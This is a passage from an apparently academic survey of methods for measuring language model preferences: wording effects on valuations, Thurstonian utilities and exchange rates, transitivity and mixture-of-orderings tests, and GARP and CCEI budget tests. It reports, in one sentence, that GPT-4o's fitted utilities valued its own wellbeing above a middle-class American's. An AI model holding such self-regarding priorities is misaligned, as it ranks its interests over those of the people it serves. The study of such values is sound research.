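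Having the models reason before answering removed or reduced most refusals of free money and made rejections at round numbers much rarer. It also lowered every model's price, though only slightly for Llama. Mixtral's price for an hour's wait fell from €7.95 to €0.55, which is hard to call an improvement for the user. Reasoning can therefore correct an obvious mistake without making the valuation more reasonable. All six models are now old, so these prices are a poor guide to what current models would accept, but the same tests would work on newer ones.

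### Wording that carries no information

Changes much smaller than a translation can also affect a model's choice. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi asked four open models to choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, and Mohammadi read the probability of each answer directly, so random sampling did not affect the results. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that one model, Muse Glimmer, would choose the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, a problem that repeating the original question would not reveal.

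Mohammadi also made ten harmless edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" and a comma with a semicolon. To compare them with a real change, he raised or lowered one flight's price by $150. The effect of each edit depends on which others are present, so he used Shapley values, which average each change's effect over every order in which the edits and the price change could be added. He then compared the total size of the ten edits' effects with the size of the price effect on 16 pairs of flights. The edits had the larger effect on half the pairs for Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, while the price change had the larger effect on three-quarters of them for the two Gemma 4 models.

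The edits also changed how strongly the model responded to price, which affects any money value calculated by dividing by the price coefficient. Raising the cheaper flight's price by $150 reduced Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it by 3.25 with the original wording, but by only 2.50 after all ten edits. The study measures these effects in log-odds, so estimating their effect on a dollar value requires an assumption. If saving three hours adds 3.0 to the log-odds under both wordings, the time saved is worth 3.0 / (3.25 / 150) = $138 with the original wording and 3.0 / (2.50 / 150) = $180 with the edited one, an increase of 30% for the same flights.

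The effect of a cue can reverse when the rest of the prompt is reworded. Writing "only $200" should make the cheaper flight more attractive, and with the original wording it raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing that flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi then tested "only" in all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits. It raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248, and the average effect was close to zero. A researcher who tested a single wording could have reported that the cue makes the flight more attractive, makes it less attractive or has no effect.

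When one flight was better on one feature and no worse on the other, every model gave it a probability above 90%, so the models could read the prices and travel times. Wording mattered most in the cases where each flight had an advantage, and a researcher needs those cases to work out how much one feature is worth in terms of another.

### Context that should change an adviser's answer

Some changes in a valuation are appropriate, as with informative anchors. A good adviser should recommend a cheaper hotel to a student than to someone on a company account, and should learn from a user's past choices. A model that valued the club at HK$1,349 for everyone would be stable but unhelpful. The hotel study is encouraging here, because most values moved in the right direction when the user's circumstances changed.

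An edit to the question should change the answer only if it would give a careful human adviser a reason to revise the advice. A limited budget or the information that the club serves breakfast would do so, but an invisible character or a semicolon would not. Other cases need judgement. Mentioning that an appointment is with a doctor could reasonably raise the price put on a delay, but a long wait may also be normal at a clinic. Mohammadi recommends deciding before the test which edits should change the answer and which only present the question differently. This prevents researchers from waiting until they see the result to decide whether an edit was noise or useful context.

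Even useful context can have too large an effect. Suppose a user once paid HK$800 more for a room that had both club access and a harbour view. That choice shows that the two features together were worth at least HK$800 to the user, but it doesn't set an upper limit. Still, a few such choices are weak evidence that club access alone is worth HK$8,500 or more. The models may have inferred that this user likes expensive rooms and then given little weight to price. A careful assistant would ask about the budget before relying on that guess.

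One test can compare the effect of rewording with the effect of a persona. A researcher might estimate the club's value under ten harmless rewordings, first without the persona and then with it. If the values lie between HK$1,200 and HK$1,500 without the persona and between HK$250 and HK$400 with it, the persona has a clear effect. If rewording alone moves the value between HK$300 and HK$1,900, a drop to HK$900 with the persona might have come from the wording.

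### Use in market research

Companies run conjoint surveys to learn what customers would pay for a new feature. A model standing in for those customers could replace weeks of fieldwork with a few hours of computing, but its values should match theirs. *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2023) compares values from models with values from human surveys. In the October 2025 version, Brand and colleagues called the models' values realistic and comparable to human estimates. In the abstract of the April 2026 revision, they describe the values more cautiously, as sometimes comparable but often inaccurate, and in some cases as having the wrong sign.

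The 2025 version, which relied mainly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, used choices because asking the model directly what a feature was worth gave poorer results. Single features were preferred to whole products because the prices of whole products are common in online text, and a model might repeat a list price instead of predicting what customers would pay.

When the type of product and the population stayed the same, training the model further on earlier surveys brought its money values closer to people's, even for features those surveys had not covered. It did not bring similar gains for new product categories or for differences between groups of customers, where a company without survey data would most want help. The 2026 version recommends using models to supplement human surveys, not to replace them.

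In *Large Language Models for Market Research*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) reach a similar position and propose a method for combining model answers with real survey data. They cite a study by Goli and Singh in which GPT-4 was much more impatient than human participants. A company that relied on GPT-4 alone could therefore overestimate what customers would pay for faster delivery, and it would have to survey real customers to discover the error.

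## Deriving utilities and exchange rates from pairwise choices

The hotel studies could estimate the monetary value of a view because every room had a price. Many questions about values involve goods without prices, such as lives saved in two different countries. A researcher can still have a model choose between many pairs of outcomes, estimate a utility for each outcome, and calculate an exchange rate, which is the number of units of one good that are worth one unit of another according to those choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed this procedure in *Utility Engineering* and applied it to GPT-4o and other models of the time. Several later studies have copied it.

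### From choices to utilities

The main experiments used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid hitting the Earth. The researchers presented two at a time as "observations about the state of the world", asked the model which implied state it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B", so it could not answer "equal" or "it depends". They typically ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, showed every pair in both orders, and pooled the answers.

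A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, turns the pooled shares into utilities. It is a random utility model with normally distributed noise in place of the Gumbel noise behind the logit rule. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the outcome with the higher mean is chosen Φ(1) = 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, that share falls to Φ(0.5) = 69%. The fitting program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed shares. As with the logit rule, the unit of utility is arbitrary.

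With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection, fitted the utilities, and then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. Choices between outcomes with very different utilities, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, add little information because they are predictable. Comparing every pair is feasible with fewer outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) did so for 144 scenarios, which took 102,960 calls at ten per pair. The same approach would need about 1.25 million calls for 500 outcomes.

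The researchers measured fit by the share of test comparisons in which the utilities predicted the preferred outcome. This accuracy rose with the size of the language model. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models, less than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes were cycles. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons are cycles.

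Both measures depend only on which outcome in a pair is chosen more often, so a fit that predicts a 55% share counts as correct even when the true share is 95%. Cycles are also unlikely when outcomes differ in desirability as much as a kayak and an asteroid strike.

### From utilities to exchange rates

For exchange rates, each outcome is a quantity N of some good X, such as a number of lives in one country. The researchers fitted a curve to the utilities of each good:

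U(N) = a ln N + b

The constant b is the utility of one unit, and a sets how quickly utility grows, with each doubling of the quantity adding 0.69a. Two amounts are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If X and Y have the same a, this gives:

Units of Y worth one unit of X = exp((b_X − b_Y) / a)

Suppose a is 1 for both goods and b is higher by 2.3 for X. One unit of X is then worth e^2.3, or about 10, units of Y. Because the exchange rate depends exponentially on b, small errors in b can change it substantially. If the true difference is 1.8, the rate is about 6, so an error of 0.5 changes it by a factor of 1.65. If a is 0.5 for both goods, the same error changes the rate by a factor of 2.7.

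Two goods have no single exchange rate when their values of a differ, for example when X has a = 1 and b = 2.3, and Y has a = 0.8 and b = 0.

| Starting amount | Equally valuable amount | Units of Y per unit of X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of Y | 0.10 units of X | 10 |
| 1 unit of X | 18 units of Y | 18 |
| 100 units of X | 5,600 units of Y | 56 |

Mazeika and colleagues combined the calculations in both directions, so the rate from X to Y is always the reciprocal of the rate from Y to X. This makes the results easier to present but hides how much the rate depends on the quantity.

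They left out any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, which is a typical miss of about 0.22. This rule checks only the shape of the curve. If every utility for one country is too high by the same amount, the curve fits just as well, but b is wrong.

The exchange rates for GPT-4o attracted attention because they suggested that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and one atheist's life as much as roughly ten Christians' lives. They also suggested that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These figures come from fitted curves, so GPT-4o may never have chosen one Japanese life over nine American lives in a direct comparison. They also describe a 2024 model and are no guide to current ones.

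### What the robustness checks cover

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the elicitation with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini using varied prompts. They used seven languages, added typing errors, altered the punctuation, rephrased the questions, gave the options labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and put long passages of software code before the questions. The utilities from different versions of the prompts correlated strongly. Changing the temperature hardly affected the mean utilities (correlations above 0.99), while changing the number of answers per question had a larger effect.

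These results support the broad ranking of outcomes, but a strong correlation is weak evidence for an exchange rate. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1.5, and rewording the prompt adds an independent error of 0.5 to each. The correlation between the two versions is still 0.95, but the difference in utility between any two outcomes has a typical error of 0.71. That is enough to change an exchange rate by a factor of 2 at a = 1 and of 4 at a = 0.5. Fitting a curve through several quantities averages out some of this error, unless rewording shifts all the utilities for one country together. Recalculating the exchange rates in each language and wording would be more informative.

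Position bias also makes pairwise choices harder to interpret. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because pooling both orders improved the predictions for many models. But pooling would also improve predictions if position were overriding weak preferences, as in the position locks described earlier.

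The distinction matters because an exchange rate is the point at which a model is indifferent. Suppose a model answers "A" in both orders whenever it compares one life in one country with anywhere from 3 to 30 lives in another. Its direct comparisons are then consistent with any exchange rate between 3 and 30.

Later versions of the method improve some of these steps. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) adds a scope test, which checks whether a model assigns higher utility to saving more members of the same religion, species or country. Exchange rates are meaningless for a good that fails this test. The study also counts an unusable answer as half a vote for each option. This keeps refusals in the data but treats them as indifference, so a model's refusals to rank nationalities will pull the exchange rates toward 1.

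*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares 500 items using 12,500 pairs, a tenth of all possible pairs, and gives every item the same variance. It also refits the utilities on 1,000 random resamples of the items. This kind of resampling would also provide a margin of error for exchange rates.

### Testing whether one ordering is enough

Deriving utilities of this kind involves assuming that every outcome has one fixed place on a single scale of value, and that inconsistent answers are noise around that place. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*.

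If A is above B on a single scale and B is above C, then A is further from C than from B. With the same amount of noise on every item, A should therefore beat C at least as often as it beats B, and at least as often as B beats C:

P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C)), if both of the latter are at least 0.5

This condition is strong stochastic transitivity. The weak version requires only that A beats C at least half the time.

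| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Holds | Holds |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Holds | Falls short by 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Fails (a cycle) | Falls short by 0.50 |

Seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters compared 50 items in each of four tasks. From each pair, they chose the funnier joke, the US city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The people were characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task under four prompts and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

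Chawla and colleagues averaged the shortfalls over all triples and compared the result with what chance would produce under a single ordering. They let the data determine how the probability of winning rises with the gap between two items, rather than assuming a particular formula such as the logit. The test rejected a single noisy ordering in nearly all combinations of model and task. The violations remained when they analysed each prompt and each order separately, so pooling different prompts or orders cannot explain them.

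Violations can be small even when the test rejects. In the separate analyses, the average shortfall beyond that expected by chance ranged from 0.0002 (Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations) to 0.092 (OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine). At 0.01, a typical comparison is off by only about a percentage point and a single ordering is still a good summary, but at 0.09 the ordering can be seriously misleading.

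### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several orderings, each consistent in itself. The idea goes back to the theory of voting. Suppose a model follows each of these orderings in a third of its answers:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

A ranks above B in two of the three orderings, B above C in two, and C above A in two. The pooled answers therefore form a cycle, although no single ordering contains one.

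In their mixture model, each answer follows ordering k with probability πₖ. It is then a coin flip with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the logit rule with that ordering's scores θ:

Pₖ(i over j) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))

The fit allows up to five orderings. The researchers summarise the result with an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of ordering k. This number is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. Human answers to the Moral Machine had three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.6.

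The table compares these numbers with the excess shortfalls for two of the tasks.

| Model | Orderings, Moral Machine | Excess shortfall | Orderings, city populations | Excess shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 0.078 | 2.99 | 0.017 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 0.026 | 2.18 | 0.017 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 0.086 | 1.11 | 0.0002 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (poor fit) | 0.039 | 3.03 | 0.030 |
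| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 0.092 | 4.86 | 0.063 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 0.086 | 1.00 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.033 | 1.00 | 0.011 |

The best evidence for the mixture is that it predicts new comparisons. When the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. Some orderings also make sense. The main human ordering gives priority to children and pregnant women, and the second gives priority to doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's only ordering resembles the main human one, with a correlation of 0.68.

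In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, however, the fitted mixture had only one ordering, although the tests for separate prompts and orders had rejected a single noisy ordering there too. Something other than a mixture must cause the violations in these cases. The clearest is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, with an excess shortfall of 0.077.

Several orderings do not necessarily reflect several sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1's main ordering of cities by population places it 41st, and two others place it third. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and the same confusion could produce several orderings on moral questions. They acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models. In simulations, their method recovered up to four orderings well but was less reliable with five, so estimates close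 to five are particularly uncertain.

### Other explanations of inconsistent choices

One alternative is that some items are noisier than others. A single ordering implies strong stochastic transitivity only if the probability of winning depends only on the gap between the two items. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) studies models of this kind, in which one function converts every gap into a probability. The equal-variance model in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* belongs to this class, but the model in *Utility Engineering* does not, because it gives each outcome its own variance.

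Suppose the utilities of A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8, 0.5 and 0.5. B is chosen over C 84% of the time, but A is chosen over C only 75% of the time, because A's utility varies so much. This violates the strong condition even though there is only one ordering. The rejections by Chawla and colleagues therefore do not by themselves refute the fits by Mazeika and colleagues.

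Unequal noise can't explain a true cycle, however, because the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B produced what looks like a cycle. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

A model may also use different features for different pairs. It might compare occupations when both people are of working age, and ages when one of them is old. The model then has no fixed set of orderings, because how it evaluates an item depends on the alternative. This can produce cycles, which Tversky described in people in 1969.

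A simple calculation can sometimes distinguish this explanation from a mixture. Any single ordering agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". For any mixture of orderings, with or without noise in the scores, it follows that:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

In the voting example the sum is exactly 2. If a model gives each of the three answers 90% of the time, the sum is 2.7 and no mixture can explain it. A sum below 2 is consistent with either explanation.

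### Transitivity when the options are two numbers

Buchanan and Foster tested much simpler options, asking twelve models to choose between investment portfolios that differed only in expected return and standard deviation. The models answered with a single token. The researchers read the logits of the seven open models and mostly estimated probabilities from repeated answers for the five closed ones. They used the log-odds from both orders of the options to remove the position effect in most tests.

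All twelve models passed two of the six tests perfectly. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and their preferences passed through indifference as one portfolio gradually improved. A third test measured how much probability the models assigned to the permitted labels, which was over 90% for every model except Llama 3.1 70B (76%).

The table shows the results of the other three tests for seven of the models, with two of the published indices converted into more familiar units. A triple is consistent if the model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The third column gives the average probability of the favoured label when both labels describe the same portfolio. This probability should be 50%. The last column gives the typical factor by which the odds between two portfolios changed after the researchers added a third that was worse than both.

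| Model | Consistent triples | Favoured label, identical portfolios | Change in odds after adding a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.7% | 96% | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 98.7% | 100% | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 98.3% | 100% | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.8% | 100% | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 58% | 1.2 |

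Most models ranked the portfolios with almost no contradictions, but the strength of their preferences depended on which other options were available. Under the logit rule, adding an option should not change the odds between the other two.

Llama 3.1 8B did well in the last two columns partly because its choices changed little in response to anything. An extra percentage point of return changed its log-odds by 0.04, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. A fine-tuning experiment shows how much this matters. When Buchanan and Foster trained versions of the Llama model to have the same preference at different strengths, a fourfold increase in strength raised the typical change in odds from 1.1 to 3.0.

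They consider the label bias harmless because an investor gets the same portfolio either way. The bias is more serious for exchange rates, because the researcher is looking for two different options that are equally good.

The study also estimates a trade-off rate between return and risk, using the utility:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures risk aversion. Every model's choices were risk-averse, but β ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. One portfolio might have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another 12% and 30%. Their utilities are 6.0 and 4.7 for GPT-4o (β = 0.007), which should choose the safer portfolio, and 6.8 and 7.8 for GPT-4o mini (β = 0.004), which should choose the riskier one.

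In this case, the researchers could check their estimate against a known preference, because they had trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0045. Their method recovered 0.00456 from portfolio pairs the model had not seen in training. The method can therefore measure a stable preference where one exists. As with the money values for hotel rooms, though, an estimate alone doesn't show that the model has a stable preference.

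### Why both studies can be right

Chawla and colleagues reject a single ordering in almost every case, while Buchanan and Foster find almost perfect transitivity. The results differ partly because the tests differ. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study tests whether the direction of preference is consistent, as in weak stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues also test whether its strength is consistent. A model whose choices look like the second row of the earlier table would pass the first test and fail the second. The portfolio study's finding that adding an option changed the strength of preferences supports this explanation. The low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering* also concern only direction.

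Both studies tested Gemma 4 31B. Its portfolio choices were 96.8% transitive, and the mixture model found only one ordering in its Moral Machine choices. However, it violated strong stochastic transitivity in all four tasks and did worst when a dominated portfolio was added.

The options differ as well. A portfolio is described by two numbers in the prompt, and it is obvious whether higher or lower is better for each, so a model can apply the same rule to every pair. People in the Moral Machine differ in age, sex, occupation and whether they are crossing legally, and there is no rule for which matters most. Cities differ in only one relevant number, their population, but the model has to recall it, which would explain why choices between cities were also inconsistent.

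Reasoning may also contribute. The portfolio models answered immediately, whereas some of the others reasoned first and might have emphasized different features on different runs. But Qwen 2.5 14B doesn't reason before answering, and its effective number of orderings for half-lives was still 4.5.

Lives in different countries fall between these cases. The prompt gives the number of lives, but a country's name has many associations, and the model may weigh them differently in different pairs. Neither study tested such outcomes.

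### What this means for a published exchange rate

If a model follows several orderings, a single exchange rate can be unstable. Suppose one unit of X is worth ten units of Y in one ordering and one unit of Y in the other. If the first ordering has a weight of 55%, the model's choices switch from X to Y at ten units of Y. If its weight is 45%, they switch at one unit. A small change in the weights, perhaps from a new prompt, would change the measured rate from 10 to 1 even though both orderings stayed the same.

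Averaging over both orderings would not help much, since a rate of 3 or 4 matches the answers from neither ordering. A user who asks once gets an answer based on only one ordering.

A researcher publishing an exchange rate should therefore calculate it separately for several wordings, languages and quantities, resampling the items each time to get a margin of error. Direct comparisons near the estimated rate are also worth running. If one unit of X is estimated to be worth ten units of Y, the model should usually choose one unit of X over three of Y, and thirty units of Y over one of X, whichever option is listed first. The share of refusals and locked answers in these comparisons shows how much of the apparent indifference is real.

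How strong a claim is justified depends on how much the rate varies across versions. If it lies between 8 and 12 in every version, "about ten" is a fair summary. If it ranges from 3 to 40, the model consistently favours X, but the figure of ten has little meaning. If the rate is above 1 in some versions and below 1 in others, the data do not show which good the model values more.

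## Testing consistency under budget constraints

A choice between two outcomes shows only that a model ranked one above the other. Having the model spend a budget reveals much more, because when it buys one combination of goods it rejects every other combination it could have afforded. Ratings reveal the least. If a model rates meat 7 and tomatoes 8, hardly any purchase would contradict those ratings, because they don't specify how many tomatoes would make up for a portion of meat.

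Economists use purchases to test whether a person's choices could all come from one stable set of preferences. The test doesn't require a set of correct answers or assume a particular formula for choice, such as the logit rule.

### What a purchase reveals

Suppose a model has $20 to spend on two goods. At prices of $2 and $1 per unit, it buys 8 units of the first and 4 of the second, written (8, 4). At prices of $1 and $2, it buys (4, 8).

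| Prices | Cost of (8, 4) | Cost of (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | $20 (bought) | $16 |
| (1, 2) | $16 | $20 (bought) |

At prices (2, 1), the model chose (8, 4), although it could have bought (4, 8) and had $4 left for more of either good. At prices (1, 2), it chose (4, 8) when it could have bought (8, 4), again with $4 left. If the model always prefers more to less, no stable preferences can explain both purchases.

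The general test uses these definitions, where xₜ is the bundle bought in round t, pₜ the prices in that round, and pₜ·xₛ the cost of the bundle from round s at the prices of round t:

- *Direct revealed preference.* xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if xₛ was affordable when the model bought xₜ, so that pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ. The preference is strict if xₛ would have cost less.
- *Indirect revealed preference.* xₜ is indirectly revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of direct preferences leads from one to the other, for example from xₜ to xᵣ and from xᵣ to xₛ.
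- *The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).* If xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or indirectly, then xₛ must not be strictly directly revealed preferred to xₜ.

GARP allows for indifference. If a model is given the same prices and budget twice and spends the whole budget on a different bundle each time, it might find the two bundles equally good.

Comparing every pair of purchases is enough to find any contradiction when there are two goods, but with three or more, a contradiction may appear only in a chain of comparisons. In the next example, the budget is always $8.

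| Prices | Cost of (2, 0, 2) | Cost of (2, 2, 0) | Cost of (0, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | $8 (bought) | $6 | $10 |
| (3, 1, 2) | $10 | $8 (bought) | $6 |
| (2, 3, 1) | $6 | $10 | $8 (bought) |

No two of these purchases contradict each other, but together they form a cycle like those in pairwise choices. The model chose (2, 0, 2) over (2, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0) over (0, 2, 2), and (0, 2, 2) over (2, 0, 2).

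### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and increasing utility function makes every purchase the best affordable one. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if a model's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of the same purchases could show that the model wasn't maximizing some utility function.

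The theorem also gives a way to construct the function. When GARP holds, each round can have a utility level uₜ and a positive value of an extra dollar λₜ such that, for every pair of rounds:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

In the two-good example, the term in brackets is 16 − 20 = −4 in both directions. So (4, 8) and (8, 4) would each need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, while Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the violations are by relaxing the comparisons. At an efficiency level e between 0 and 1, xₜ counts as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradictions remain. In the two-good example, each rejected bundle cost $16 out of $20, so the contradiction disappears once e falls to 16/20, giving a CCEI of 0.8. In the three-good example, the CCEI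 is 6/8 = 0.75.

A program can calculate it as follows:

1. Fill a cost matrix with pₜ·xₛ for every pair of rounds.
2. Choose an efficiency level e and mark every direct preference at that level.
3. Add the indirect preferences (the transitive closure). For each round r, mark t as preferred to s whenever t is preferred to r and r to s.
4. Look for a contradiction, meaning a pair in which t is preferred to s but pₛ·xₜ < e × pₛ·xₛ.
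5. If there is a contradiction, try a lower e, and otherwise a higher one, halving the remaining interval each time (bisection).

In the two-good example, levels of 0.5 and 0.75 pass, 0.875 and 0.8125 fail, and 0.78125 passes. After twenty halvings of the interval, the answer is within a millionth of 0.8.

Removing any one link breaks a cycle, so e only has to fall far enough to remove the link where the rejected bundle is closest in cost to the one bought. If the rejected bundles had cost $16 and $19, the CCEI would be 0.95. When there are many cycles, the worst one determines the CCEI. A model that makes one large mistake in 25 rounds can therefore have a lower CCEI than a model that makes many small ones. An index that counts how many rounds must be dropped to satisfy GARP would rank the first model as more consistent.

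People often take a CCEI of 0.95 to mean that the consumer wastes 5% of the budget. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, calls that reading questionable and warns that the index can disagree with other plausible measures of irrationality. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index as a measure of how far a consumer is from reaching a given level of satisfaction at the lowest cost. This disagreement is about how to interpret the index and doesn't affect the test of GARP itself.

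A more practical problem is that exact ties can give a model a CCEI of 1 even though its choices violate GARP. Suppose a model with $10 buys (2, 8) at prices (1, 1), where (6, 4) also costs $10. With $16 at prices (2, 1), it buys (6, 4), although (2, 8) would have cost only $12. GARP fails, but at any e below 1 the tie no longer counts as a preference, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that this almost never happens if the prices are random draws from a continuous range, each choice depends only on its own prices and budget, and the model spends everything. The money pump index instead measures how much money a trader could extract from the model. In the earlier two-good example, a trader could buy each bundle where it costs $16 and sell it to the model where it costs $20, gaining $8 on sales of $40, or 20%. This index is positive whenever GARP fails, but a tiny change in a purchase can make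 it jump.

### Designing a test that a careless model would fail

Two purchases can contradict each other only if their budget lines cross. If the budget is the same and both goods are cheaper in one round than in another, everything affordable at the higher prices is also affordable at the lower ones, so no pair of choices that use up the budget can violate GARP. Relative prices therefore need to change between rounds.

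A test with few budget lines is weak, even if the lines cross. Suppose a model picks a random point on each budget line in the two-good example. Its choices contradict each other only if each bundle was affordable in the other round. Only a third of the points on each line meet this condition, so the chance of a contradiction is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%, and a random chooser would pass 89% of the time. With 25 rounds there are 300 pairs of purchases to compare, and random choosers almost always fail.

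Researchers should check whether the budgets used can reveal inconsistent choices by simulating random choosers on them, a method known as the Bronars test. This method assumes that careless choices are spread evenly along the budget line. Models may favour certain splits, so it is worth adding a second benchmark that draws each simulated choice at random from the model's real choices on the same budget. If these simulated choosers also get high scores, the test provides little evidence about the model's consistency.

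The purchases must also use up the budget. Suppose a model has $20 to spend on two goods priced at $2 and $1, but buys 4 of the first and 8 of the second for $16. If the program treats the amount spent as the budget, the analysis ignores the unspent $4, which could have bought two more units of the more expensive good. Asking for shares of 100 points makes such errors easy to detect, because the shares must add up to 100. The researcher should report how many answers were invalid, since dropping them and asking again may remove the model's worst choices.

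Each round should ideally have its own conversation, as in a scope test, so that the model can't match its earlier answers. Separate conversations also satisfy Andrews's condition that each choice depend only on its own prices and budget.

### How GPT-3.5 and later models scored

The first such study of a language model was *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. GPT-3.5 Turbo played a human decision maker who repeatedly divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. The goods were:

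- *Risk:* two assets, only one of which would pay out
- *Time:* a payment today and a payment in a month
- *Social:* money for the decision maker and money for a stranger
- *Food:* meat and tomatoes

Chen and colleagues collected 100 sets of 25 rounds for each pair of goods at temperature 0 and calculated one CCEI per set. They also recruited 347 Americans, who each did one version of the tasks. In simulations, 99.9% of random choosers violated GARP.

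The table gives average CCEIs, except in the column showing the share of GPT-3.5's sets with no violations. The last two columns come from variations of the task. In one, the prompt gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", with the same budgets. In the other, the model chose from a list of 11 bundles on the budget line.

| Goods | No violations | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, prices reversed | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
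|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95% | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89% | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81% | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92% | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in the original task, but inverting the exchange rate removed this advantage. People's consistency scores also fell, though by less. Raising the temperature or assigning the model a different age, sex, education level or ethnic group made no clear difference.

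A model could avoid contradictions without responding to prices, so Chen and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between relative prices and relative quantities. This correlation should be negative, since people usually buy less of a good when it becomes more expensive. In the risk task, it was −0.98 with the original prices and −0.05 with reversed prices. In the social task, it rose from −0.95 to +0.27, so the model tended to buy slightly more of the good that had become more expensive.

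In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models. In their baseline, the model answered one round at a time and could see its earlier answers. They also tried putting all 25 rounds in a single prompt and offering 21 fixed options. Each cell gives the average CCEI for the risk task, then for the social task.

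| Model | Baseline | All rounds in one prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

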